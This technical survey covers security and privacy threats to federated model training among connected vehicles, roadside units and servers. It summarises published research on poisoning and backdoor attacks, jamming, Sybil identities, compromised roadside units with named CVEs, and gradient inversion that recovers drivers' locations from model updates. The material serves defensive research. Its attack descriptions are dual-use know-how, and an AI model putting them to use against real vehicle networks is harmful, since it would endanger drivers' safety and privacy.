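# Security and privacy threats to model training in the Internet of Vehicles

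## How connected vehicles train models together

The Internet of Vehicles is the network of vehicles, roadside equipment and servers that exchange data with each other. Carmakers and road authorities use it for hazard warnings, traffic signals and navigation. Many of these services now depend on machine-learned models, which are programs controlled by numbers, called parameters, that a computer has adjusted to fit example data. A model that recognises pedestrians or estimates remaining battery range improves with data from many cars in many places. Cars can send their raw recordings to a company that trains the model, or they can use federated learning, in which each car trains the model on board with its own data and shares only an update, meaning the new parameters or the change in them.

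Keeping the recordings in the car helps protect privacy, but a model update depends on the data used to compute it, so someone who receives the update may be able to reconstruct part of that data (gradient inversion). A dishonest participant can also send an update that damages the shared model (poisoning).

### Vehicles, roadside units and servers

A vehicle in such a network has sensors, a computer that can train a model, and a radio. A roadside unit is a fixed radio station that communicates with passing vehicles and forwards data to a server. It may also combine the vehicles' model updates. The server belongs to a carmaker, a supplier or a road operator and is usually in a data centre.

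Vehicles exchange data with each other directly over short-range radio. Volkswagen's version, Car2X, uses a variant of Wi-Fi and has a range of up to 800 metres, according to the company's *A milestone for greater road safety*. Vehicles use the same kind of radio to connect to a roadside unit, but only while they are within range, a period called the contact time. The roadside unit normally sends the data to the server over a fixed line. A car can also reach the server over the mobile phone network. *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe* (2025), a presentation from C-Roads, the European programme that deploys connected-vehicle services, treats short-range radio and 4G or 5G as complements.

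### The data at stake

*Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2022) sorts a car's data by source. Cameras, radar and laser scanners record the surroundings, including other people's faces and number plates. Inside the car, satellite positioning and motion sensors log location, speed and acceleration, and some cars also monitor the driver for fatigue or phone use. Radio messages add the positions and movements of nearby vehicles. *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning in Internet of Vehicle Applications* (Islam and Zulkernine, 2025) also lists fingerprints and face scans for unlocking the car, contact lists, and driving habits such as braking and choice of route.

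Privacy researchers discuss location more than any other kind of vehicle data. A location trace is a series of timestamped positions, and over a few weeks it shows where a person sleeps and works. Xie and colleagues point out that past trips to a psychiatrist, a hospital or a place of worship can reveal a person's health or religion. *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (Yuca, Matyunin and colleagues, 2025) also lists locations, routes and behavioural patterns among the primary privacy concerns in connected cars.

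### The dispute over central collection

Carmakers have good reasons to want the recordings themselves. In January 2026 the Volkswagen Group began to extend a German programme to around 40 European countries. After an emergency braking or a sudden swerve, the cars of consenting customers send in camera images, speed and steering angle. Škoda's *Volkswagen Group launches initiative for greater road safety* (2026) describes such data as much more useful than tests with prototypes or simulations. Customers can withdraw consent at any time, but the pedestrians and cyclists in the images have no such choice. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists further objections to collecting data centrally: a central store can leak everyone's data at once, long uploads delay applications that need quick answers, and organisations that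 distrust each other will not pool their data.

A leak of this kind came to light in December 2024. Flüpke and Kreil of the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, reported in *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is parked") that data from 807,357 Volkswagen Group electric cars had been poorly protected. The coordinates had six decimal places for 468,721 of the cars, which is precise to about 10 centimetres, and one decimal place for the other 338,636, or about 10 kilometres. More than 600,000 customer records held names and e-mail addresses, some with birth dates, phone numbers and home addresses, and a user number linked customers to cars. The speakers could work out from the location data where someone lived, shopped and took their children to school, and who worked for German intelligence agencies. Volkswagen had left a diagnostic function reachable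 and, according to the speakers, had forgotten to shorten the coordinates. The company replied that it had fixed the error and that the leak had not touched sensitive information such as passwords or payment data, according to a news agency report carried by CarSifu, *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024). That reply omits the cars' movements, the most revealing part of the data. In the European Parliament, Złotowski (2025) questioned in *Data leak affecting owners of Volkswagen Group electric vehicles* whether one company should collect so much personal data at all.

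In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused General Motors (GM) and its subsidiary OnStar of collecting and selling drivers' data without proper consent. The case involved no break-in. The FTC alleged that GM recorded some users' precise location as often as every three seconds and sold it, along with each instance of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving, to buyers that included consumer reporting agencies. Insurers then used the agencies' reports to set prices or refuse cover. GM settled, so these remain allegations. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2026, bars GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, it also requires GM to get express consent before collecting connected-vehicle data, with exceptions such as emergencies.

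Federated learning would have helped with these two cases to different degrees. Volkswagen told customers that it used charging behaviour to improve batteries and their software, and a battery model could suit on-board training well. The Automotive Edge Computing Consortium, an industry group, tested a similar use, predicting an electric car's range. AECC (2024) found that personalised federated training was more accurate than central training, with almost a tenth of the network and computing load. The trial simulated driving habits, so the accuracy may not carry over to real drivers. GM's conduct is harder to prevent by design, because a company that wants to sell driving records can train its models on board and still collect the records.

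### One training round, in three layouts

Training proceeds in rounds. A round is one cycle of sending out the model, training locally and combining the updates. In the layout with a single server, the server first sends the current parameters to the vehicles. Each vehicle then measures how badly the model does on its own data and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error:

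$$w_k \leftarrow w_k - \eta\,\nabla F_k(w_k)$$

Here $w_k$ stands for the parameters on vehicle $k$, and $F_k$ is the average error over that vehicle's samples. The gradient $\nabla F_k$ gives how fast the error rises as each parameter increases, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The vehicle repeats the step many times. One pass through all its data is an epoch, and engineers choose how many epochs to run before each upload. More epochs reduce the number of transmissions but let the vehicles' models drift further apart.

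After local training the vehicles upload their parameters, and the server replaces the old model with a weighted average:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of samples on vehicle $k$ and $K$ the number of vehicles. This rule is called federated averaging, and its result is the aggregate. Suppose three vehicles have 100, 300 and 600 samples, and after local training a certain parameter stands at 2.0, 1.0 and 3.0. The new value is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 2.3. A plain average would give 2.0; the third vehicle pulls the result upward because it holds most of the data. Real models have thousands to billions of parameters, and the server does the same sum for each.

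*Evaluating the Impact of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on CAN Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses this layout. Vehicles train a model to detect intrusions on the CAN bus, the internal network that connects a car's control units. They publish their model weights on one message channel, and the server publishes the averaged model on another.

A second layout puts roadside units between the vehicles and the central server. They can serve as the edge servers in the general scheme that *Hybrid Hierarchical Federated Learning over 5G/NextG Wireless Networking* (2026) describes. The central server sends the model to several edge servers, and each passes it to the clients it covers. The clients train and return their models, and the edge server averages them. After a fixed number of these rounds, each edge server sends its average to the central server, which combines them into one. If the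 first two vehicles of the example report to one roadside unit, that unit computes (100 × 2.0 + 300 × 1.0) / 400 = 1.25. The third vehicle is alone at another unit, which forwards 3.0. Weighted by 400 and 600 samples, the server's result is again 2.3. The two layouts give the same result here because each roadside unit averaged only once. With several local rounds before each central average, the groups train from different starting points and the results diverge.

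The server now receives only 1.25 for the first pair, so it cannot work out either vehicle's value, but the roadside unit still has both. The lone vehicle gains nothing from the extra layer. In *Nautilus*, Wu et al. (2026) propose a version in which roadside units also plan how much work each vehicle does. In their design, a blockchain, a shared record that participants cannot secretly rewrite, stores short digests of the updates for spot checks.

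In decentralised federated learning, vehicles can also train without a server by exchanging models directly with their neighbours. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), each vehicle trains on its own data, sends its model to every vehicle within one radio hop, averages the models it receives with its own, and repeats the process. Information from more distant vehicles arrives through intermediaries over several rounds.

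If the three example vehicles are in a line and only the second is in range of both others, they hold 1.25, 2.3 and about 2.33 after one exchange. They don't yet share a single model, but further exchanges bring their values together. Without more training, the values would settle near 2.27, slightly below the server's 2.3, because each vehicle's influence now depends on its neighbours' data as well as its own. On a real road, the order in which vehicles meet would also change the result.

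According to *Mobility-Aware Multi-Task Decentralized Federated Learning for Vehicular Networks* (2025), the reason to accept the untidiness of decentralized training is that fast vehicles pass a roadside unit so briefly that much of their data goes unused. To work around this, some designs that keep the roadside unit weight each vehicle according to how long it stays in range, and at least one ignores vehicles that are about to leave.

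### What runs on public roads

Europe has 2.5 million vehicles equipped with the radios and around 3,000 roadside units, according to Juan Alamo, a safety engineer at Toyota, cited by Traffic Technology Today in April 2026. Volkswagen had by then built more than two million cars with Car2X, so it probably made most of Europe's equipped vehicles. Austria has roadside units along its whole motorway network.

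China has more stations, but so far only a modest share of its new cars can use them. 范 (2026), in the National Business Daily article *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X？*, reports over 11,000 roadside units at the start of 2026. In the first half of the year, buyers took delivery of 344,000 passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X, the direct radio standard derived from mobile phone technology, or 4.03% of cars delivered. If those cars were spread evenly, two new cars that met on the road would both have the radio about once in 600 meetings, leaving few chances for vehicles to train models together directly. The share may rise quickly. A draft national standard would require the radio in new commercial buses and lorries 25 months after it takes effect, and an unnamed industry source told the newspaper that work on a wider mandate had begun.

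The United States is at an earlier stage. In slides from 2025, the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) lists 2,437 roadside units, including unfinished and planned ones, and 215 onboard vehicle units for a project led by Utah. That project is one of three sites in a $60 million federal programme. Two of the sites had held their readiness demonstrations by September 2026, with carmakers' own vehicles taking part, according to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*.

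All of this equipment carries warnings, positions and signal timings, and neither Volkswagen nor USDOT describes any exchange of model updates over it. The car industry does use federated learning in production, but between training sites rather than between vehicles. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes a system that ran for more than a year and produced a dozen driving models, including detectors for traffic signs and parking barriers. Its participants are two training sites and a server in Japan. The raw data has already left the cars, but the system keeps it from crossing national borders, since privacy laws in China, the European Union and elsewhere restrict such transfers. The server also takes updates from one site at a time, so it does not use the weighted average described above.

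As far as these companies and agencies have disclosed, training across moving cars and roadside units is therefore still limited to research papers, which test it mostly in simulation. Measurements of attacks on this training also come from research done mostly in simulation.

### Signed messages and pseudonyms

A radio message that can make a car brake needs proof of origin. The sending vehicle signs the message with a private key, a secret number stored in its radio unit, and attaches a certificate in which an authority vouches for the matching public key. The receiver checks the certificate and the signature and drops the message if either fails. A valid signature proves that a certified device sent the message and that nobody altered it, but a certified car with a broken sensor or a dishonest owner can still sign a false report.

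A permanent certificate would let anyone with a few receivers follow a car across a city. Vehicles therefore switch between pseudonyms, which are short-lived certificates that sign messages without revealing the vehicle's lasting identity. One authority knows which vehicle applied and another issues the pseudonyms, so neither alone can link a vehicle to its pseudonyms. Messages signed this way are pseudonymous rather than anonymous, although Volkswagen calls its Car2X notifications anonymised. Anyone receiving the messages can tell that those signed with the same certificate come from one car, and switching certificates hides little when no other car is nearby.

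Model training runs over many rounds, so an operator who wants to exclude a vehicle that keeps sending bad updates must recognise it from one round to the next. Pseudonyms make this difficult because they are designed to prevent such recognition. The CAN intrusion study used TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, and authentication that shuts out unauthorised vehicles. These measures protect updates on their way to the server, but the server itself reads them in full.

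### Types of attacker

An outsider has no valid credentials and so cannot produce a signature that other vehicles accept. An outsider can still listen to unencrypted radio traffic, jam it or replay old messages.

An honest-but-curious party is a legitimate participant that follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. In research papers, this is usually the server operator. It could also be whoever runs the roadside unit when aggregation happens there, or any neighbouring car in decentralised training. The party's messages look normal, so detecting it is nearly impossible, and protection has to limit what it receives.

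A malicious insider also has valid credentials but breaks the rules, for example by sending a false update. Signatures do not stop this attacker, though they can help identify the device afterwards.

Colluding vehicles cooperate or are under common control. They may appear to follow the protocol fully while pooling what they know elsewhere, or they may send false updates together. One attacker can also run several fake participants, known as Sybil identities. Pseudonyms make this easier if a single car holds several valid certificates at once and nobody checks how many it is using.

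## What can be attacked on each link

What an attacker can do depends on its place in the network. A neighbouring car, a hacked roadside unit and the operator of the server receive different data and can change different things.

### Vehicle to vehicle

*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) reports that every vehicle broadcasts its position, speed, heading and brake status in a safety message ten times a second. Any receiver in range must be able to read these messages immediately, so vehicles sign them but do not encrypt them.

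In decentralised training, two vehicles can encrypt the models they exchange so that a third can't read them, but each still receives the other's complete model. With a single server, only the server's operator receives each vehicle's model. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022) examined peer-to-peer training in general and found that dishonest participants can become as powerful as the server in federated learning. On a road, a vehicle's neighbours keep changing, so more strangers would receive its model, though each would see fewer successive versions.

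Safety messages can also become training data when vehicles use the messages they receive from other vehicles to train a model to recognise false ones. Researchers often use VeReMi, a public dataset of labelled, simulated safety messages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) lists some of the false messages in it: a vehicle may report a fixed position, a position shifted by a constant distance, or random positions and speeds. It may also send correct values too late to be useful.

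*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) tests a backdoor attack that falsifies the positions and labels in part of this data. When a vehicle trained alone, corrupting a tenth of its messages made it accept 94% of the malicious test messages that carried the same false position. When vehicles shared their models, corrupting ten vehicles made the average vehicle accept just over 20%, and reaching 90% took 70 corrupted vehicles. The paper concludes that sharing makes training more resilient. This is true for the vehicle under attack, but sharing also spreads the corruption to other vehicles. If the ten corrupted vehicles had trained alone, only they would have learned the false rule, and they are about a tenth of the 94 vehicles with data.

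An attacker can corrupt the shared model without changing any labels. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that alters a tenth of the harmless messages on compromised vehicles so that they resemble malicious ones. The shared model then let through malicious messages with the same features, and let through more of them as the number of compromised vehicles rose. Its accuracy on unaltered messages barely changed, so a routine accuracy test would not reveal the attack. The paper also tests a defence in which each vehicle searches its data for messages that are labelled harmless but look malicious, then relabels or deletes them before training. This kept the attack's success low. The defence helps a vehicle whose data someone else has altered, but a dishonest owner could switch it off.

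In both experiments, the attacker changes data that the vehicle has already stored. Neither shows that a stranger could do the same by radio alone. VeReMi provides labels, but a real vehicle would have to work them out, perhaps by comparing messages with its own radar readings. A false message that passed this comparison would enter the training data labelled as true.

Even an outsider without credentials can cause a vehicle to send false data. Medam describes counterfeit satellite signals that make a vehicle compute the wrong position, which it then signs and broadcasts without detecting the error.

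Jamming needs no credentials either. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, an earlier study by largely the same team as Demir and colleagues, measured its effect on 100 simulated vehicles, 94 of them with data. The vehicles learned to classify safety messages as harmless or malicious, where guessing would score about 0.5. Average accuracy was 0.800 without an attack, 0.741 when the researchers cut off the 50 vehicles that had performed best, and 0.681 when they cut off all of them, which left each vehicle to train alone. Cutting off 50 vehicles therefore removed about half of the accuracy gained from sharing. The weakest vehicle's accuracy fell further, from 0.703 to 0.560 and then to 0.472.

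The simulation represented jamming by deleting links and did not model radio signals. An attacker would not normally know which vehicles perform best, but it could observe which have the most neighbours. Cutting off the 70 vehicles with the most neighbours did slightly more harm than cutting off the 70 best performers (0.690 against 0.719). Reaching that many moving vehicles for as long as training lasts would be harder than identifying them. A single roadside jammer would affect only nearby vehicles, and cutting off ten vehicles lowered the average by 0.003.

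Adding jamming to false labels did not always lower accuracy further. With all labels reversed on 47 vehicles, average accuracy was 0.662, and jamming a second group of 47, which could overlap with the first, lowered it to 0.472. With 70 corrupted vehicles, the same jamming raised accuracy from 0.531 to 0.562, probably because it stopped some of the corrupted models from spreading.

Some decentralised designs keep their records on a blockchain and let participants compete to add the next entry. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) points out that an attacker can improve its chance of controlling the record by jamming honest competitors.

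### Vehicle to roadside unit

When a roadside unit runs the training, it announces a task, chooses among the vehicles in range that volunteer, and averages only the updates that arrive in time. *Cybersecurity Threats in Connected and Automated Vehicles based Federated Learning Systems* (Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq, 2021), an early threat model for this link, describes this procedure. If too few vehicles answer in time, the unit abandons the round, so an attacker who jams its radio can stop training for every vehicle in range.

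Encryption prevents a listener from reading the updates, but the listener can still see when a vehicle transmits and how much. *BlocksecRT-DETR* (Tahera, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) includes attackers who use such patterns to infer who is taking part. Knowing that a vehicle took part also shows that it was within range of the unit receiving its updates at that time.

The 2021 threat model concentrates on vehicles that send false updates. In its basic attack, one vehicle repeatedly drives through the unit's range and sends random numbers as its updates. It may use its own credentials or ones stolen by intercepting messages. In the second attack, the vehicle uses Sybil identities to improve its chance of being selected.

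Al Mallah and colleagues simulated both attacks with morning traffic in downtown Toronto, where vehicles trained a model to predict the average speed on a stretch of road. In light traffic, the single attacker raised the prediction error by about 0.115 km/h and the Sybil identities raised it by about 0.22 km/h. In heavy traffic, the increases were only 0.025 and 0.045 km/h, because the roadside unit accepted at most ten vehicles per round and often left the attacker out. No driver would notice errors of this size. The error for central training without an attack, about 0.005 km/h, is implausibly small for real traffic, so the figures may be on a different scale, and the contrast between light and heavy traffic is more informative than the numbers.

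Part of this threat model is out of date. Al Mallah and colleagues wrote that no mechanism was in place to authenticate safety messages, but Medam describes a North American certificate system in which vehicles sign every one. An attacker who intercepts a signed message gets the certificate and signature, but not the private key needed to sign new messages. To impersonate a vehicle, the attacker has to extract the key or take over the device that holds it. The same team's follow-up paper, *Defense via Behavior Attestation against Attacks in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Badu-Marfo, Al Mallah and Farooq, 2024), assumes the second route, in which the attacker has compromised the vehicle's on-board unit physically, wirelessly or with malware.

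*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) assumes a system with current protections, in which vehicles hold pseudonyms and send their updates to the server over encrypted TLS connections. The attackers are vehicles that registered normally and have valid credentials, or honest vehicles that malware later took over. They label hazardous road surfaces as safe (label flipping), and neither the certificates nor the encryption prevents this.

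Liu and Papadimitratos make it possible to exclude such a vehicle despite its changing pseudonyms by letting the server link its updates within one training run. The server can then lower the vehicle's rating and eventually bar it, but cannot link its participation in different runs. Tahera and colleagues protect anonymity more strictly, using signatures that let roadside units link two updates only if they arrive in the same round. This catches a vehicle that submits twice in a round, but a vehicle that sends one bad update per round starts each round with no record of the earlier ones.

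An attacker may take control of the roadside unit itself. *CVE-2025-25732* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes an access-control flaw that lets an attacker gain full control of two roadside unit models made by Kapsch TrafficCom. *CVE-2025-25735 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), adds that software running on the same models can rewrite their flash memory, where a change could survive a restart. These records describe flaws rather than known break-ins, but they make a compromised roadside unit a realistic assumption.

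If the unit combines the updates, encryption on the radio link ends there, so an attacker who controls the unit can read each vehicle's update separately. The attacker can also decide who takes part, leaving out honest vehicles or favouring accomplices, and can send back a false model in place of the true average. A vehicle would have trouble noticing the false model because it never sees the other vehicles' updates.

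Many defences do not consider an attacker who compromises a roadside unit or the server. *IPEK* (2026), a study of malicious insiders, assumes that roadside units are trustworthy and always reachable. Liu and Papadimitratos assume that nobody can compromise the server.

Tahera and colleagues do consider dishonest roadside units. In their design, each vehicle sends its update to several units, every unit computes the average, and the units compare short digests of their results. The system accepts a result if a majority of digests agree, so it can tolerate two dishonest units out of five. The blockchain part of the system added 400 milliseconds per round. The design also weakens privacy, because every unit receives every vehicle's update. And the digests match only if the honest units averaged exactly the same updates. If an update reached four units but not the fifth, the fifth would look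 dishonest. The researchers did not encounter this problem because they ran their tests on a single server with five simulated participants.

### Roadside unit to server

A roadside unit that aggregates vehicles' models sends the server one model and one sample count for the whole group. To read or change them, an outsider would have to break into a fixed line that is normally encrypted. Cutting the line is easier and removes the whole group's contribution.

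A roadside unit has a great deal of power because the server receives only group averages and cannot check them against the individual updates. In the earlier example with three vehicles, the first unit reported 1.25 for two of them and had 40% of the total weight. If it reported 2.25 instead, the global value would rise from 2.3 to 2.7. The first vehicle, with 100 of the 1,000 samples, could raise the global value by only 0.1 if it overstated its own update by the same amount.

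*TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) studies this problem for connected devices in general, with edge servers in place of roadside units. Each device reports only whether a parameter should go up or down, and the edge server forwards the majority vote. The paper treats the edge server as honest but curious towards its devices, because it operates under a service agreement, but as possibly malicious towards the central server, because different organisations may run the edge servers and have no reason to trust each other.

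The protocol detects or corrects an edge server that gives inconsistent data to different parties. It does not detect one that consistently reports the wrong majority, though there is a proven limit on the damage this can do. The protocol also hides each group's vote from the central server, as long as the central server and the edge servers do not collude. If some edge servers do collude with the central server, the protection covers only the remaining honest ones.

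*Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning* (Alqattan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which captured edge servers did surprisingly little damage. The researchers trained image classifiers with 100 participants and 20 edge servers, then had up to ten of the servers reverse the sign of their model's parameters. Errors rose by at most 0.4% on two simple image collections and by 3% to 4% on a harder one. The researchers credit the repeated averaging, but that is hard to accept, since ten reversed models should largely cancel ten honest ones in a plain average. The result may depend on details such as how often the captured servers attacked, and it is weak grounds for trusting roadside units. In the same experiments, layered training was more vulnerable to backdoors than training with a single server.

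Roadside units can also forward the vehicles' updates to a zonal unit that aggregates them, as in the design by Badu-Marfo and colleagues. If the vehicles sign and encrypt their updates for the zonal unit, a captured roadside unit can do little more than delay or drop them. However, the zonal unit can then read every individual update, so the privacy risk moves there from the roadside units.

Badu-Marfo and colleagues tested their defences by using five roadside units as the training participants and making one or more of them send random numbers. Checking whether each participant's model moved towards the global one worked in all three scenarios. Comparing a participant's successive updates worked well against constant noise but poorly when the attacker alternated between honest and false updates.

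### What signatures and encryption stop

Signatures are very effective against outsiders. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) reports a test with aerial vehicles in which authentication rejected all 166,744 forged messages. Without it, the vehicles accepted 163,874. In a second test, authentication also rejected all 161,082 replayed messages. A replayed message has a genuine signature, so the receiver also has to check the message's age. Medam names timestamps and certificate expiry as ways to do this. Link encryption keeps outsiders from reading updates. Combined with authentication, it also stops man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an attacker secretly alters messages between two parties who believe they are communicating directly (*A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management*, 2026).

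An insider passes all these checks, because a signature identifies the sender but doesn't prove that the content is true. As a partial remedy for safety messages, Medam proposes that a car use its own radar and cameras to check another vehicle's claimed position, but this design has not yet been tested.

The receiver cannot check a model update against the data behind it, because that data stays in the vehicle. It can only compare the update with others or try it on test data. Liu and Papadimitratos point out that honest updates differ widely, because vehicles drive in different places and at different times, so a poisoned update can pass for an unusual honest one. Homomorphic encryption would keep a roadside unit from reading updates but would not prevent poisoning.

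Once an operator identifies a dishonest insider, it can revoke the vehicle's certificates. However, *Security Analysis of 5G NR Device-to-Device Sidelink Communications* (2025) found that the specifications for the direct 5G link between vehicles lack detailed procedures for detecting anomalies and revoking certificates. Even after revocation, the vehicle's earlier updates remain in the model unless the operator undoes their effect.

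| Link | Attack | Attacker's position | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle to vehicle | Reading models | Neighbour taking part in training | Receives each neighbour's complete model |
| Vehicle to vehicle | False safety data in training | Vehicle with valid credentials, malware on the victim, or outsider sending false satellite signals | Model can learn to accept false messages |
| Vehicle to vehicle | Jamming | Outsider within radio range | Average accuracy fell from 0.800 to 0.741 with 50 vehicles cut off, and to 0.681 with all cut off |
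| Vehicle to roadside unit | Traffic analysis | Outsider within radio range | Can learn who takes part, and when |
| Vehicle to roadside unit | Impersonation or Sybil identities | Holder of stolen keys or of a compromised on-board unit | False updates count as genuine, with more influence when traffic is light |
| Vehicle to roadside unit | Compromised roadside unit | Intruder or dishonest operator | Reads single updates, chooses participants, returns a false model |
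| Roadside unit to server | False group average | Intruder or dishonest operator at the roadside unit | Shifts the global model with the weight of the whole group |
| Roadside unit to server | Reading group averages | Server operator | Sees a single vehicle's update only if the group has one member or the roadside unit colludes |
| Roadside unit to server | Cutting the line | Outsider with access to the cable | Removes the whole group's contribution |

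## How location can be recovered from model updates

Someone who receives a vehicle's model update and knows the model can often work out where the vehicle has been, even though the update contains no coordinates. Researchers have measured this with data from mobile phones, recorded bus journeys and simulated cars.

### Why an update carries traces of its data

A neural network, a model built from layers of simple units, can be trained to predict mobile signal strength from position. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the latitude by one parameter and the longitude by another, then adds a third parameter, the bias. For each measurement, training calculates how strongly the error responds to the unit's result, a number written here as $g$. The gradient for the bias is $g$, and the gradient for the latitude parameter is $g$ times the latitude, so dividing the second gradient by the first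 gives the latitude.

The division is exact only if the gradient came from a single measurement. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) notes that earlier direct calculation methods worked on layers of this kind but became much less effective with several training examples. It proposes methods for harder cases.

Devices usually train on a batch, a group of measurements whose gradients they average. Bakopoulou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Location Leakage in Federated Signal Maps*, proved what a receiver can recover from a batch of $B$ measurements at positions $x_1$ to $x_B$:

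$$\hat{x} = \frac{g_1 x_1 + g_2 x_2 + \dots + g_B x_B}{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_B}$$

The result is a single position, an average weighted towards measurements with a larger $g$. Suppose a car took three measurements, at 0, 100 and 200 metres along a street. If all three have the same $g$, the formula gives 100 metres, the true average. If the third has twice the weight of the others, the formula gives 125 metres. The proof requires that the network begins with a layer like the one described and that its biases are still changing.

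### Gradient inversion as a search

Gradient inversion usually works by searching for the data instead of calculating them directly. As an optimisation problem, it reads:

$$(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) = \arg\min_{x',\,y'} \; D\big(\nabla_w \ell(x', y'),\; \nabla_w \ell(x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the vehicle's real data, such as a position and the signal strength measured there, and $x'$ and $y'$ are invented data. The symbol $\nabla_w \ell$ stands for the gradient that the data produce on the current model, and $D$ measures how much two gradients differ. The attacker knows the gradient of the real data from the update, but not the data themselves. It starts with invented data, computes their gradient, compares it with the real one, and adjusts the invented data until the match stops improving.

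To recover location from a model update, the attacker needs the model's structure and current parameters. A server running federated learning has both because it sent the model out, and it can run the search afterwards on its own computers.

Gradient inversion dates from 2019, and researchers first applied it to images and text, according to *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024). *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that later attacks can handle large batches and combine information leaked over many rounds. However, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that many published successes depend on simplified models or idealised training conditions that differ substantially from real deployments.

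This objection is weaker for location than for camera images, because an image has thousands or millions of unknown values and a position has only two. One network in the 2021 study had about 145,000 parameters, so the server received far more numbers than it needed to find a latitude and a longitude.

### Average positions from phone measurements

Network operators want maps of signal strength. Phones can train a model for such a map by federated learning, and cars could do the same. Bakopoulou and colleagues simulated the training for phones with real recordings from seven devices, made over four months on a university campus of about three square kilometres. They tested whether an honest-but-curious server could locate the person with the most measurements.

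In one example, the search used an update based on a week of measurements and ended 20 metres from their true average position. Different starting points led to the same place. The average position may be somewhere the person never went. For someone who divides the week between home and work, it lies between the two.

Shorter rounds avoid much of this problem because a person covers less ground in an hour than in a week. With one round per hour, the recovered positions traced a coarse path and clustered around the person's home and workplace. The researchers scored the whole set by earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points must move to match another. The distance was 5.3 for hourly rounds and 7.6 for weekly ones, compared with 21.33 for random guesses on the campus. Even weekly rounds revealed the home and workplace because the person kept returning to them.

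A car covers much more ground between updates than a pedestrian. If it drives 100 kilometres along a straight motorway in the hour between two updates, its average position is 50 kilometres from either end and reveals little about the destination. The average does identify the neighbourhood if the car spends that hour in a few neighbouring streets. Shorter training rounds would give a curious server more positions, each averaged over a shorter stretch of road.

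### What blurs the average

The recovered position tends to be less precise when the measurements in a batch are more widely spread. Uneven weights usually make little difference if every measurement comes from one car park, but the same weights can move the result by kilometres if the measurements come from all over a city. Bakopoulou and colleagues proved that the error has an upper limit, which rises with this spread. Their experiments showed that the error itself also rose, which the higher limit alone does not guarantee.

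The search also becomes less reliable as the model improves. When a model fits the data well, its predictions are too high at some positions and too low at others, so the values of $g$ have different signs and add up to almost zero. In the street example, values of 1, 1 and −1.9 would put the car 2,800 metres away in the wrong direction. When the researchers trained on the same week of data in every round, the search began to fail after about nine rounds, and in the worst case its result was a kilometre from the average.

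Local training adds another source of error. If a phone takes many steps before uploading, each step uses slightly different parameters, but the server can observe only the parameters at the start and end. Using smaller batches and five passes through the data raised the earth mover's distance from about 7.6 to 9.7 and also made the signal map more accurate. However, the home and workplace were still recognisable.

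Newer attacks weaken this protection. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) estimates the gradient at several points along a likely path between the two endpoints, while earlier methods of this type used only one point. The new method recovered images more faithfully than the strongest of them on several measures. Ghosh and Bhattacharya did not test it on locations, but the hidden steps it tries to account for are the same.

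A device can also choose its training data to mislead the server. In one method that Bakopoulou and colleagues tested, the phone grouped its positions into clusters and trained on one measurement from each, using less than 1% of the data. With several local training steps, this raised the earth mover's distance to 15.23. The typical location error was about 350 metres, compared with under 30 metres for a single training step on all the data, and more than 60% of the searches ended outside the campus. Prediction accuracy barely fell. Choosing the same number of measurements at random gave much less protection, so the benefit came mainly from the wider spread of the chosen positions.

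Another method trains on the positions farthest from the true average. With day-long rounds and several local steps, the error in the recovered location was 844 metres, compared with 676 metres for the clustering method, but the model was somewhat less accurate. Distance from the average is a poor measure of privacy here because the server still recovers a point near the selected measurements, which come from a place the person visited. The person may especially want to hide an unusual trip, such as one to a hospital.

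The other participants' routes also affect how easily a target can be located. When their routes differ from the target's, the shared model learns more slowly, so the updates stay informative for longer. In a test with London data, adding one participant with a dissimilar route left the target easier to locate than adding one with a similar route. A fleet spread over a large region would probably resemble the dissimilar case.

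### Roads and routines as additional clues

Bakopoulou and colleagues gave the server little outside knowledge. A real attacker would know that cars stay on roads and do not jump across a city between two measurements.

In a second paper, *Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) used this knowledge to attack models that predict a person's next location. They tested the attack on 100 users from each of three location datasets, one of which covered New York bus journeys. The attack starts each search from the position recovered in the previous round, moves any off-road result to the nearest road, and averages several recoveries of the same position.

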